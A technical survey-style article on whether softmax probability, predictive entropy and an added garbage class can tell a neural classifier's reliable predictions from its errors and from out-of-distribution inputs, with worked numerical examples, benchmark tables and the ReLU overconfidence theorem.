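# Garbage classes and softmax probability as confidence signals for neural classifiers

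## What would a classifier's confidence have to tell us?

A neural classifier is a neural network that assigns each input, such as a photograph or a sentence, to one class from a fixed list. Its builders choose the list and train the network on examples of every class. The trained network then picks a class for every input, even a picture that could fit two classes or shows something not on the list. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues, 2021) starts from the closed-set assumption that test inputs come from the same distribution as the training data. An input that fits this assumption is in-distribution, and any other input is out-of-distribution.

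The assumption can fail badly in ordinary use. Dietterich (2021), in *Machine Learning Methods for Robust Artificial Intelligence*, a set of lecture slides, describes a classifier he helped build to identify freshwater insects, which biologists count to assess the health of streams. It covered 54 classes with an accuracy of about 90 percent. But the United States has some 1,200 species of freshwater insect, and field samples can also contain small rocks, leaves and trash. A simple estimate in 2011 put the equal error rate at 20 percent, which means that at the threshold where the two error rates are equal, the system would accept a fifth of the unfamiliar specimens and reject a fifth of the familiar ones. Dietterich concluded that nobody could use the classifier without first dealing with the novel classes.

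The biologists needed a number with each prediction that they could use to decide which predictions to keep. The candidates that take the least extra computation are already in the network's output.

### From logits to probabilities

Take a classifier with K classes. For each input its last layer produces K raw scores, called logits, one per class. A logit zₖ can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax function exponentiates the logits and divides each result by their sum:

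pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The K outputs are positive and add up to one, so one can read them as probabilities. The network's prediction is the class with the largest, and that largest value is the maximum softmax probability. A second summary, predictive entropy, uses all K values:

H = −Σₖ pₖ ln pₖ

Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability. It reaches its maximum, ln K, when all K classes have equal probability. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

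Suppose a network with three classes produces the logits 5, 2 and 1 for some photograph.

| Class | Logit | Exponential | Probability | Share of the entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 5 | 148.41 | 0.936 | 0.062 |
| Dog | 2 | 7.39 | 0.047 | 0.143 |
| Rabbit | 1 | 2.72 | 0.017 | 0.070 |
| Sum | | 158.52 | 1 | about 0.27 |

The prediction is "cat", with a maximum softmax probability of about 0.936. The entropy is about 0.27 nats, well below the maximum of ln 3, or about 1.10. Because the exponential grows quickly, a lead of three points over the next-highest logit gives "cat" nearly all the probability. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so logits of 105, 102 and 101 would give the same three values.

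Outputs with the same maximum probability can have different entropies. For example, (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) both have a maximum of 0.5, but their entropies are 0.69 and 1.04 nats. In practice the difference between the two measures seems to be small. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) mainly tested the maximum, but they also tried the divergence of the output from the uniform distribution, which for K classes is ln K minus the entropy. Its results correlated highly with those of the maximum.

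Both summaries are also limited because none of the K outputs stands for "none of these". Softmax probabilities always add up to one across the K classes, so a classifier for cats, dogs and rabbits divides the full probability among those three even when the input is a photograph of a teapot.

### Three reasons to distrust a prediction

Sometimes an input is ambiguous between known classes. *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (2021) gives the example of a handwritten digit somewhere between a 1 and a 7. This is aleatoric uncertainty, which more training data will not remove. The best a network can do is split the probability between the two digits, which softmax is well suited to do.

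In other cases the network has made a mistake. The photograph plainly shows a dog and "dog" is on the list, but the prediction is "cat". A better network, or more examples of that kind of dog, might have led to the right answer. Dietterich lists two common sources of such errors: regions of the input space with little training data and regions with noisy training labels.

The input may also belong to no known class, in which case every available prediction is wrong. A low, evenly spread output would warn of this, but ordinary training doesn't require one. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes a cat-dog classifier that receives a picture of an airplane. The classifier was trained to find features that separate cats from dogs. If the airplane has some of those features, the output can be a confident "cat", although the airplane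 looks like neither animal. The paper argues that a score of this kind measures doubt about *which* class is right, and that people use it as if it measured whether *any* class is right. This objection concerns what the score means. Experiments are still needed to measure how often the score is low on outside inputs anyway.

*Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment that distinguishes the two kinds of doubt. The experiment added digits with several plausible labels to MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, then tested networks on these digits and on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing pictures. Softmax entropy separated the clear digits from the ambiguous ones. On the clothing, it took values across the whole range, and the same picture could get low entropy from one network and high entropy from another trained on the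 same data. According to the paper, standard benchmarks often don't reveal this failure because they contain few ambiguous images. A good benchmark result may therefore be a poor guide to how well softmax entropy works on a camera feed full of half-hidden objects.

A deployed system faces all three problems at once, but researchers mostly study them separately. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026) points out that even methods meant to handle both errors and outside inputs are usually evaluated on each separately.

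### New classes and new appearances

"Out-of-distribution" covers two situations that call for different responses. Under semantic shift, the input belongs to a class that was absent from training. Under covariate shift, the class is known but the inputs look different. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) defines covariate shift as a change in the distribution of inputs while the probability of each label given the input stays the same. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a large benchmark, gives the example of a blurry dog, which a classifier should still label "dog", and counts such images as in-distribution. Flagging one discards a correct answer, unless the blur has also led the network to the wrong label, in which case the user would want the flag. When Zhang and colleagues added such images to the tests, every current method had significant difficulty.

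Many tests do not make this distinction. Wang, Vaze and Han (2024) cite a common example in *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*. A network trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, has to reject pictures of scenes from the Places dataset. Those pictures differ from ImageNet's in both content and general appearance, so a high score may reflect either difference. Dietterich objects that telling two datasets apart is usually easier than spotting a new class within one, because the datasets differ in their overall image statistics, and that the easier task seldom arises in real use. For example, a network that reads postal codes is unlikely to receive a picture of a shirt.

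Benchmarks account for some of this by sorting outside inputs into "near" and "far". For CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes such as airplane, bird and truck, Zhang and colleagues count photographs of other objects, such as bottles and apples, as near, and digits, textures and scenery as far. ImageNet's classes are too varied to divide outside inputs by content, so the benchmark sorts datasets by how hard they are for existing detectors and labels the harder ones near. The result that near inputs are hard to detect on ImageNet therefore follows from how the benchmark defines "near".

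*Reducing Network Agnostophobia* (Dhamija, Günther and Boult, 2018) divides everything outside the known classes into two sets. Known unknowns are the outside classes from which the network's builders collected training samples. Unknown unknowns are all the other outside classes, which the network first receives in use. In one of the paper's experiments, the ten digits were the known classes, handwritten letters were the known unknowns, and characters from Devanagari, the script of Hindi, were the unknown unknowns. The set of possible outside classes is infinite and any training sample is finite, so unknown unknowns always remain.

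### Two cheap signals

Dhamija and colleagues name two established ways to handle inputs from outside the classifier's list of classes. The first is to set a threshold on the softmax output and refuse to answer when the output falls below it. The second is to add a "background or garbage class", an extra output trained on outside examples so that the network can reject an input.

Two commenters on LessWrong, an online forum, informally reached the same two ideas while discussing *Humans are very reliable agents* (alyssavance, 2022), a post arguing that machine-learning benchmarks reward good average performance while tasks like driving demand a good worst case. Ivan Vendrov guessed that existing networks could reach "6-7 nines" of accuracy on MNIST, meaning about one error in a million or in ten million, if they could decline the most confusing 0.2 percent of digits. When Ash Gray asked how,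 Vendrov suggested first applying a known method for making the output probabilities trustworthy, then having the system answer "I don't know" whenever no digit's probability reaches 90 percent. Gray accepted that for MNIST but was less convinced for harder tasks, and wondered whether one could feed the network random noise, abstract shapes and other irrelevant material in training "and label it all as 'garbage' or whatever".

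Neither of them reported a test. A threshold needs no outside data or retraining, but a low maximum probability can come from any of the three problems, and you can't tell which from the number alone. A garbage class addresses only the third problem, by giving "none of these" its own output. It doesn't directly help with a digit that lies between 1 and 7, or with a clear image of a dog that the network labels "cat".

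### Ranking inputs and meaning what the number says

Vendrov's first step is to make the probabilities trustworthy, because a 90 percent threshold relies on the stated probabilities matching the observed frequencies. A network is calibrated when they match, so that 80 percent of the answers it gives at 80 percent are right. Even then, the threshold only limits errors to at most about one in ten accepted answers. Reaching six nines would require nearly all the accepted answers to have probabilities far above 90 percent.

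A confidence score's calibration is separate from its ability to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. If a network outputs 0.999 with every right answer and 0.99 with every wrong one, it is badly calibrated, because the answers it scores at 0.99 are always wrong. But the score ranks every right answer above every wrong one, so a threshold of 0.995 would catch every error. If another network is right on 90 percent of inputs and outputs 0.90 every time, it is perfectly calibrated, but its score can't help decide which answers to refuse.

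The usual measure of ranking is the AUROC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate as the threshold moves, and the area under it equals the chance that a randomly chosen good case scores higher than a randomly chosen bad one. Suppose three correct predictions have scores of 0.98, 0.94 and 0.70, and two wrong ones have scores of 0.90 and 0.60. The correct prediction scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of one correct and one wrong prediction, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 83 percent. Random scores give 50 percent on average. Any transformation that preserves the order of the scores leaves the AUROC unchanged, so a high value is not evidence of calibration.

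When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier of MNIST digits, its average maximum softmax probability was 91 percent. Real digits tended to score even higher, and the AUROC for telling digits from noise was 90 percent. They concluded that softmax probabilities are misleading as direct statements of confidence but often good enough for detection.

### A measure with two meanings

The AUROC averages over all thresholds, but a working system has to use one. Many papers therefore also report the FPR95, the false-positive rate at the threshold that detects 95 percent of the positives. However, these papers differ in which group counts as positive.

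Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, count in-distribution images as positive, so their threshold accepts 95 percent of those images and the FPR95 is the share of outside images it also accepts. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, count outside inputs as positive, so their threshold flags 95 percent of those inputs and the FPR95 is the share of in-distribution inputs it also flags. For the maximum softmax probability on CIFAR-10, the first paper reports an FPR95 of 34.7 percent in one test, and the second reports an average of 34.9 percent. These figures measure different errors, so their similarity does not mean that one result replicates the other.

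The two versions of FPR95 can differ greatly on the same scores. Suppose that 90 of 100 ordinary inputs score 0.99 and the other ten score 0.40, while all 100 outside inputs score 0.60. Keeping 95 of the ordinary inputs requires lowering the threshold to 0.40, which admits every outside input and gives an FPR95 of 100 percent. If the aim is instead to catch 95 of the outside inputs, the threshold must rise to just above 0.60. That rejects only ten ordinary inputs, so the FPR95 is 10 percent. The AUROC is 90 percent either way, because swapping the groups and reversing the sign of the score doesn't change which pairs are ranked correctly.

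When outside inputs are rare, even a low false-alarm rate can make most alarms false. If 100 of 10,000 inputs are outside inputs, a detector that catches 95 of them with a 10 percent false-alarm rate also stops 990 ordinary inputs, so more than nine in ten alarms are false.

Becktor, Schöller and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects*, found papers that cite one another but switch between the two versions without mentioning it, and proposed separate labels for them. Both versions are still in use. Zhang and colleagues treat out-of-distribution inputs as positive, while *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) treats in-distribution inputs as positive.

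## How well does the largest softmax probability separate good predictions from bad ones?

Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed the maximum softmax probability as a baseline in 2016, when it was already known that neural networks could be wrong with high confidence. To measure how useful the probability was, the two researchers trained ordinary classifiers for images, text and speech, and scored every test input by the probability of its predicted class. They tested error detection by comparing the scores of a network's right and wrong answers on inputs from the same source as the training data. They tested out-of-distribution detection by comparing the scores of those inputs with the scores of inputs from a different source.

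### Catching the network's own mistakes

On images and text, right answers clearly tended to score higher than wrong ones. All figures in the table are percentages.

| Task | Test error | AUROC | Mean probability on wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 1.7 | 97 | 86 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 5.0 | 93 | 80 |
| CIFAR-100 photographs (100 classes) | 20.7 | 87 | 66 |
| Film reviews, positive or negative | 11.9 | 82 | 74 |
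| Newsgroup posts, 15 topics | 7.3 | 89 | 53 |
| Parts of speech in newswire | 3.7 | 96 | 71 |
| Parts of speech in tweets | 12.6 | 89 | 69 |

On the image tasks, the largest softmax probability separated correct predictions from wrong ones less well as the error rate rose. The film reviews had the lowest AUROC. With only two classes, the largest probability can't fall below 50 percent, so the average of 74 percent on wrong answers is about halfway between 50 and 100 percent.

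When errors are rare, most flagged answers can be correct even if the AUROC is high. Hendrycks and Gimpel therefore also reported the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged answers that are wrong, and the area averages it as the threshold moves to catch more of the errors. Random flagging gives an area equal to the error rate. On MNIST the area was 48 percent, against 1.7 percent for random flagging, and on CIFAR-10 it was 43 percent against 5. So even with an AUROC of 97 percent, the network would have read about half of the flagged MNIST digits correctly.

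### Catching inputs from elsewhere

For the CIFAR-10 network, the AUROC was 95 percent against photographs of scenes and 97 percent against random noise. The MNIST network reached 96 percent against handwritten non-digit characters, but only 85 percent against printed letters. Handwritten characters arguably look more like MNIST digits than printed letters do, so how similar the inputs looked to a person was a poor predictor of how hard they were to detect.

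The film-review classifier separated its usual reviews from product reviews with an AUROC of 95 percent, compared with 82 percent for separating its correct predictions from its mistakes. A network trained on 15 newsgroup topics reached 75 percent when the outside inputs were posts on five other topics. The part-of-speech tagger, trained on newspaper text, reached 80 percent against tweets but only 61 percent against weblogs, the lowest result, and its average maximum probability on the weblogs was 93 percent. Hendrycks and Gimpel note that the weblogs were unusually close to newswire in style. The detector also scored each word separately, and a tagger can label many of the words in a blog correctly, so a high probability on those words is a failure only if the aim is to identify the source of the text.

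The speech experiments support this reading. One network recognised the individual sounds in English recordings. Adding noise from airports, restaurants and trains more than doubled its mistakes, and the AUROC for spotting noisy recordings was 98 percent or more. A second network had an error rate of 29.7 percent on clean recordings and 30.4 percent on noisy ones. Its AUROC averaged 80 percent and was 68 percent with restaurant noise. The maximum probability thus seems to detect inputs that confuse the network, but it can miss a change of source that barely alters the network's answers.

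The same paper showed that the network's internal features contained information missing from its output. An added component, trained on those features to tell clean recordings from artificially noised ones, raised the average from 80 to 97 percent, even though the test used different noises from those in its training.

An extra output class can interfere with detection. The first speech network had a "blank" output, to which it assigned a high probability at most moments of a recording. Detection worked only after the experimenters left out the blank's logit and computed the softmax over the remaining outputs.

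### How a score can rank well and still mislead

A perfectly calibrated network can give its wrong answers an average probability of 80 percent, so that average alone doesn't prove overconfidence. Suppose a network answers 100 inputs. It assigns a probability of 1 to 75 of its answers, all of which are right, and 0.8 to the other 25, of which 20 are right. This network is perfectly calibrated and has the same 5 percent error rate as the CIFAR-10 network, yet all five of its wrong answers have a probability of 80 percent. Its AUROC is about 89 percent, since 75 of the 95 right answers score above every wrong one and the other 20 tie with them.

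When an input belongs to none of the classes, every answer is wrong, so any high probability overstates the chance of being right. The MNIST network's average on random noise, for example, was 91 percent. Someone who sees a single score of 91 percent can't tell that real digits tend to score even higher. The score is informative only when compared with the scores that the same network gives to ordinary inputs.

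Errors and out-of-distribution inputs can also call for different thresholds. The CIFAR-100 network's largest softmax probability averaged 66 percent on its wrong predictions and 77 percent on random noise. A threshold between those averages would tend to reject the errors but accept the noise.

### Maximum or entropy?

The maximum and the entropy always rank inputs by confidence in the same order when there are two classes, but their rankings can differ when there are three or more. Suppose a classifier for cats, dogs and rabbits produces (0.60, 0.20, 0.20) for one picture and (0.55, 0.45, 0) for another. The first prediction is more confident as measured by the maximum. The second is more confident as measured by entropy, which is 0.69 nats compared with 0.95 for the first, because its probability is split between only two animals.

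Theory supports using the largest softmax probability to detect errors. If the network is calibrated, a prediction with a maximum of 0.60 is right 60 percent of the time and one with a maximum of 0.55 is right 55 percent of the time, however the remaining probability is divided among the other classes. There is no such argument for out-of-distribution inputs, where a wide spread of probability over many classes may be a useful warning.

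In practice, the largest softmax probability and entropy detect errors about equally well. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (Kalita and Singh, 2026) tested 16 combinations of convolutional network and dataset. The average AUROC for error detection was 87.6 percent with the maximum and 87.0 percent with entropy. Entropy was ahead only on retinal scans, by 0.4 points. *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) compared the two measures on four video datasets. Each did better on two of them, always by less than half a point.

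*A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) reports a larger difference. Its main measure is the error rate among accepted predictions, averaged over all thresholds, so lower is better. On ordinary CIFAR-100 test images, a convolutional network scored 7.0 percent with the maximum softmax probability and 7.7 percent with entropy. Entropy did better when the outside inputs came from Tiny ImageNet, a collection of small photographs in other classes, with 28.9 percent compared to 32.1 percent for the maximum. But entropy did slightly worse than the maximum when the new classes came from CIFAR-10, so it has no general advantage on outside inputs either.

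### Error detection since 2016

Many later papers reported scores that beat the maximum softmax probability at finding errors. Jaeger and colleagues suspected that the testing methods partly explained these results. A method that changes how the network trains also changes which mistakes the network makes, and a network that makes many obvious mistakes can have a high AUROC. Their average error rate among accepted predictions avoids this problem because it penalises a method both for making errors and for failing to catch them.

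AUROC and the combined measure can rank methods differently. ConfidNet trains an extra part of the network to predict the network's reliability. By AUROC, it beat a softmax baseline averaged over 50 runs of the network with different neurons switched off at random. But the averaging also made the classifier more accurate, and on the combined measure the averaged softmax did better, with 6.7 percent against ConfidNet's 7.3 on CIFAR-100 (lower is better).

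Jaeger and colleagues compared the methods on six image collections, including tissue slides and photographs from wildlife cameras. They also tested blurred or otherwise corrupted images, and unfamiliar varieties of known classes. No method from the literature beat the softmax baseline across this whole range. The baseline, with or without the averaging, was best or close to best everywhere except on inputs from new classes.

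They also found that rounding had put the baseline at a disadvantage. Computers usually store probabilities as 32-bit numbers, and the largest such number below 1 is about 0.99999994. When the top logit exceeds the others by roughly 17, its probability rounds to exactly 1, so all such inputs get the same confidence score. For a vision transformer, a newer type of image network, this happened to 82 percent of CIFAR-10 test images. The AUROC for error detection was 85.9 percent with 32-bit numbers and 94.9 percent with 64-bit numbers. Switching to 64-bit numbers adds almost no computation, and a published comparison that uses 32-bit numbers may understate the baseline by more than the gain it reports for a new method.

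The baseline's results from 2026 are much the same. In *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, Shin and Kim (2026) compared it with 18 existing scores on networks trained on ImageNet. The test images were corrupted, drawn in unusual styles or naturally difficult, but all belonged to known classes. The table gives the average AUROC for error detection, in percent, for the baseline and three scores designed for outside inputs. Energy is the logarithm of the sum of the exponentiated logits. Deep kNN measures the distance from an input to nearby training examples in the network's internal features, and ASH alters those features before the network computes its logits.

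| Score | ViT-B/16 (transformer) | ConvNeXt-B (convolutional) | EfficientNet-B4 (convolutional) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 85.4 | 85.3 | 83.2 |
| Energy | 77.4 | 76.0 | 67.5 |
| Deep kNN | 49.4 | 52.5 | 68.4 |
| ASH | 65.7 | 75.9 | 57.8 |

Only one of the 18 rival methods had a higher AUROC than the baseline on any of these three networks, and it did so on one network, by 0.02 points. Combining the baseline with information it lacks did help. The new method in Shin and Kim first removes the main directions of variation from the network's internal features, because those directions mostly separate the classes and the softmax output already reflects them. It then measures how far the remainder lies from that of correctly classified training images in the predicted class, and adds this to the softmax score with a small weight. The AUROC rose by 0.08 points on the transformer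 and by 0.9 points on EfficientNet-B4, where the baseline was weakest. The largest loss across 385 test conditions was 0.02 points. The method still can't detect a mistake whose features look typical of the wrong class.

Extra computation does not guarantee a better confidence score. Kalita and Singh tested the idea that a trustworthy prediction should stay the same under small changes to the image, such as a slight rotation or blur. On unaltered images, a score based on this idea had an AUROC of 81.9 percent, against 87.6 percent for the maximum probability, and took 8 to 15 times as long to compute. The images whose labels flipped were mostly those with a small gap between the two highest logits, which the softmax output already shows. Averaging the network's probabilities over shifted and mirrored copies of an image worked better, raising the AUROC from 92.0 to 93.9 percent on 14 CIFAR-10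 networks.

Results are less settled for medical images. Kalita and Singh cite a 2026 benchmark by Steinmetz and colleagues that tested medical classification under changed conditions and found no single score consistently best. Two studies of segmentation, where a network classifies every point of a scan, suggest why results vary. In *Convolutional, State-Space and Transformer Liver-Tumor Segmentation Models Trained on Hepatocellular Carcinoma*, two networks had average maximum probabilities of 0.41 to 0.46 on the scans where they failed completely. A transformer averaged about 0.98 on its complete failures, so a threshold that rejects the other two networks' failures would accept the transformer's. *A Real-World Evaluation of Failure Detection for Liver CT Segmentation* used scans from 73 clinical sites and found that training-based failure detectors performed best.

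Even when confidence ranks predictions usefully, people may still have to handle many of the cases. *MedJev* (2026) describes a medical image model that scores every candidate answer and takes its confidence from those scores. It was right on 62.3 percent of 36,286 test cases. On the 14.4 percent of cases with the highest confidence, it was right 92.7 percent of the time. To get that accuracy, a clinic would have to refer about six in seven cases to a clinician, and the model would still be wrong on about one in fourteen of the rest.

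### Out-of-distribution detection since 2016

The baseline is easier to beat on outside inputs, but the best-performing score changes from test to test. The benchmark by Zhang and colleagues reports these AUROC values, in percent, for the same four scores on networks with ordinary training.

| Score | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 88.0 | 90.7 | 76.0 | 85.2 |
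| Energy | 87.6 | 91.2 | 75.9 | 89.5 |
| Deep kNN | 90.6 | 93.0 | 71.1 | 90.2 |
| ASH | 75.3 | 78.5 | 78.2 | 95.7 |

ASH beat the baseline by more than ten points on far inputs to the ImageNet network but fell more than twelve points below it on both CIFAR-10 tests. The ImageNet column comes from a convolutional network, and Zhang and colleagues found that ASH degraded significantly on transformers. This may also explain part of its poor performance at error detection. On near inputs to the ImageNet network, no score that works on an already trained network beat the baseline by much more than two points.

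Better training can improve detection more than a better confidence score. A linear classifier on top of DINOv2, a large network trained on unlabeled images, outperformed an ordinary ImageNet classifier of the same type in every detection test. Training on artificially varied images raised ASH's result on near inputs from 78.2 to 82.2 percent, the best in the benchmark, and raised the baseline by 1.5 points.

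More recent tests on small images found no advantage for newer scores such as energy. When Kalita and Singh tested 14 CIFAR-10 networks on pictures of house numbers, the AUROC was 89.0 percent for the maximum softmax probability and 88.9 percent for energy. With CIFAR-100 photographs, the AUROC was 85.3 percent for both scores.

Methods that are better at detecting outside inputs are often worse at finding errors. Ray and Srivastava (2026) credit Xia and Bouganis with this observation in *VOLTA*, and the two tables show it for ImageNet, though the networks differ. Energy and Deep kNN both beat the baseline on far inputs but lost to it at finding errors, by wide margins. Liu and colleagues describe the same problem with outlier exposure, which trains a network to give flat probabilities on outside examples. This improves detection of outside inputs but compresses the range of confidence on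 ordinary inputs, which makes right and wrong answers harder to tell apart.

The energy score can favour a picture whose class is less clear. Suppose that one picture produces the logits 12, 11 and 1, and another produces 7, 1 and 0. Their energy scores are about 12.3 and 7.0, so energy favours the first picture, which has strong evidence for some known class. But that evidence is split between two classes, so the maximum softmax probability is only 0.73, compared with 0.997 for the second picture. The overall size of the logits, which softmax probabilities ignore, can help to show whether an input resembles the training data, but the differences between logits matter more for judging whether the network has chosen the right class.

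The choice of test also determines what counts as a failure. When Zhang and colleagues added unfamiliar-looking images of known classes to the ImageNet test, the baseline's AUROC fell from 76.0 to 60.8 percent on near inputs and from 85.2 to 72.3 percent on far ones. But the network's accuracy on the known classes also fell, from 76 to 54 percent, and the benchmark counts a low score on these images as a fault even when the network's prediction was wrong. Jaeger and colleagues object to this kind of scoring, arguing that if the purpose is to stop wrong answers, the test should score by whether the answer was wrong, whatever the source of the image.

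## Why can the softmax probability mislead in both directions?

A threshold on the maximum softmax probability accepts some out-of-distribution inputs because the network assigns one class a probability near 1, and it rejects some ordinary inputs because their class is unclear. Both errors arise because the softmax function discards information from the logits.

### What softmax removes

Adding a constant c to every logit multiplies every exponential by exp(c), which cancels because it appears in both the numerator and the denominator of the softmax formula. Logits of 105, 102 and 101 therefore give "cat" the same probability, 0.936, as logits of 5, 2 and 1 or logits of 0, −3 and −4. A network might produce high logits for a picture full of cat features and low ones for a picture with hardly any, but if the cat logit exceeds the dog and rabbit logits by the same margins in both cases, the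 probabilities, and therefore the entropy, will be identical.

Multiplying the logits does change the output. Doubling 5, 2 and 1 gives 10, 4 and 2, which raises the probability of "cat" to about 0.997. Halving them lowers it to about 0.74, and in both cases the order of the classes stays the same. Anything that widens the gaps between the logits therefore makes the output look more certain, whether or not the input resembles a cat.

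### Certainty far from the training data

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that these gaps can grow without limit in ReLU networks, a common type whose units leave positive values unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. The proof also covers networks with convolutional layers, residual layers and pooling.

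Suppose we fix which units are switched on, meaning that they pass on a positive value, and which output zero. The whole network then reduces to multiplying the input by fixed numbers and adding constants, so each logit is an affine function of the input x:

fₖ(x) = vₖ · x + aₖ

A finite network has finitely many on/off patterns, so the input space splits into finitely many regions, each with its own vₖ and aₖ. Each region is the set of inputs that satisfy a list of linear inequalities. It is therefore convex, meaning that the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it.

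Now multiply an input x by a growing factor α. The inputs αx lie on a ray from the origin. A ray that leaves a convex region can't return to it, and there are only finitely many regions, so the ray must eventually enter one that it never leaves. From there on, the logit of class k is αsₖ + aₖ, where sₖ = vₖ · x is the slope of that class along the ray. If class m has the uniquely largest slope, its probability is

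pₘ = 1 / (1 + Σ exp(−α(sₘ − sₖ) + aₖ − aₘ))

where the sum runs over all the other classes. Every difference sₘ − sₖ is positive, so every exponential shrinks to zero as α grows, and pₘ tends to one.

For example, suppose that along some ray the cat logit has slope 2 and constant 0, the dog logit has slope 1 and constant 3, and the rabbit logit has slope 0.5 and constant 1.

| α | Cat logit | Dog logit | Rabbit logit | Largest probability |
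|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 1.5 | 0.82 (dog) |
| 3 | 6 | 6 | 2.5 | 0.49 (cat and dog tie) |
| 10 | 20 | 13 | 6 | 0.999 (cat) |

The confidence drops only where the ray crosses the boundary between "dog" and "cat". Beyond the boundary it rises towards certainty, even though the input is moving further from the training data.

The proof requires that no two classes have the same vₖ within a region, so two classes can tie for the largest slope only in exceptional directions. *Analysis of Confident-Classifiers for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Vernekar, Gaurav et al., 2019) points out that confidence would stay below one where such a tie occurs, but that ordinary training does nothing to produce ties. It also notes that entropy tends to zero wherever the maximum probability tends to one, so switching to entropy doesn't help. Dividing all the logits by a constant doesn't help either,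 because it shrinks every slope by the same factor and the largest stays the largest.

Hein and colleagues contrast this with the radial basis function network, an older design whose logits are weighted sums of terms that shrink with distance from the training examples. Far from all the examples, every logit is close to zero and the probabilities approach 1/K. Both designs use the same softmax function, so the ReLU network's rising confidence comes from how it extends its logits far from the training data.

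Some newer networks fall outside the theorem. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (Rashid, Hacker and colleagues, 2024) shows that layer normalisation, which rescales the activations separately for each input, bounds the logits computed after it. Transformers normally use layer normalisation. Batch normalisation, common in convolutional networks, bounds the logits on the training data but not necessarily on a distant test input. Even bounded logits can produce a confident mistake, because a lead of seven points was enough for a probability of 0.999 in the table.

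### What remains of the theorem for images

Pixel values have a limited range, so an image can't be multiplied by ever larger factors and remain a valid image. Hein and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem doesn't directly apply to images, but they tested whether multiplying the input could still produce high confidence. They took 10,000 random noise images and searched for the smallest factor that raised a network's confidence to 99.9 percent. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on MNIST digits, 8.1 for CIFAR-10, 9.9 for CIFAR-100 and 28.1 for SVHN, a set of house number photos.

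Most of the scaled pictures had pixel values above the permitted maximum. When the researchers clipped these values to the valid range, the networks still classified between 98.7 and 99.9 percent of the pictures with more than 95 percent confidence. Valid images that get near-certain but meaningless predictions are therefore easy to make. These images are also peculiar, because multiplying uniform noise by 28 and clipping it leaves about 96 percent of the pixel values at their maximum, which makes the picture almost white.

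The same networks were less confident on unaltered images from other sources. The CIFAR-10 network's maximum probability averaged 95 percent on its own test images, 80 percent on house numbers, 76 percent on CIFAR-100 photographs and 74 percent on classrooms. The MNIST network averaged 99 percent on digits, 82 percent on letters and 65 percent on clothing. On smoothed noise it averaged 46 percent, compared with the 91 percent that Hendrycks and Gimpel measured for their MNIST network. The two experiments used different noise, and Hein and colleagues also trained with a penalty on large weights, which they say reduces overconfidence by itself. Their networks averaged 100 percent only on noise images altered to raise the confidence.

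An average softmax probability of 80 percent on house numbers is still far too high for a classifier of animals and vehicles. Distance along a ray explains this poorly, because house numbers are ordinary pictures with ordinary pixel values.

### Different inputs with the same features

Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu argue in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* that the usual illustration of the problem, a plot of a classifier with only two input variables, gives the wrong intuition about images. In such a plot, the easiest way to create an outlier is to scale up the values of a training example. Doing this to a handwritten digit only makes it brighter, which is hardly a reason for a classifier to reject it. A classifier with two input variables also has no complex features to extract, whereas deep image networks rely on them.

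Their account begins with the final-layer features, the list of numbers z from which the network computes its logits. Leaving out the added constants, which tend to be small, the logit of class k is

zₖ = |wₖ| |z| cos θₖ

where wₖ is the weight vector of the class and θₖ is the angle between wₖ and z. Training shapes the features to respond to whatever distinguishes the known classes. An outside input usually activates them more weakly, which makes |z| smaller, or in an unfamiliar combination, which lowers the largest cosine.

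Both changes reduce confidence if the weight vectors have equal lengths and point as far away from one another as possible, an arrangement that Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu found to be roughly true of trained networks. If the vectors have length one, and z is equally far in angle from all the classes except its nearest, the largest probability is

p = 1 / (1 + (K − 1) exp(−|z| (1/(K − 1) + cos θ)))

where θ is now the angle to the nearest class. With ten classes, |z| = 10 and cos θ = 0.9, this gives 0.9996. Halving |z| lowers it to 0.95, and reducing the cosine to 0.5 as well lowers it to 0.70. A softmax score can thus respond to unfamiliar inputs although nobody trained it to.

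Two experiments support this account. In one, the researchers froze the final weight vectors of small networks in various arrangements, trained the networks on three MNIST digits, and tested them on pictures of clothing. Accuracy on the digits stayed at about 99.5 percent, but only evenly spaced or freely trained vectors gave a high AUROC. In the other, they fed a digit classifier about 134 million random black-and-white 9×9-pixel patterns. The patterns with the highest confidence were noisy but recognisably digit-like.

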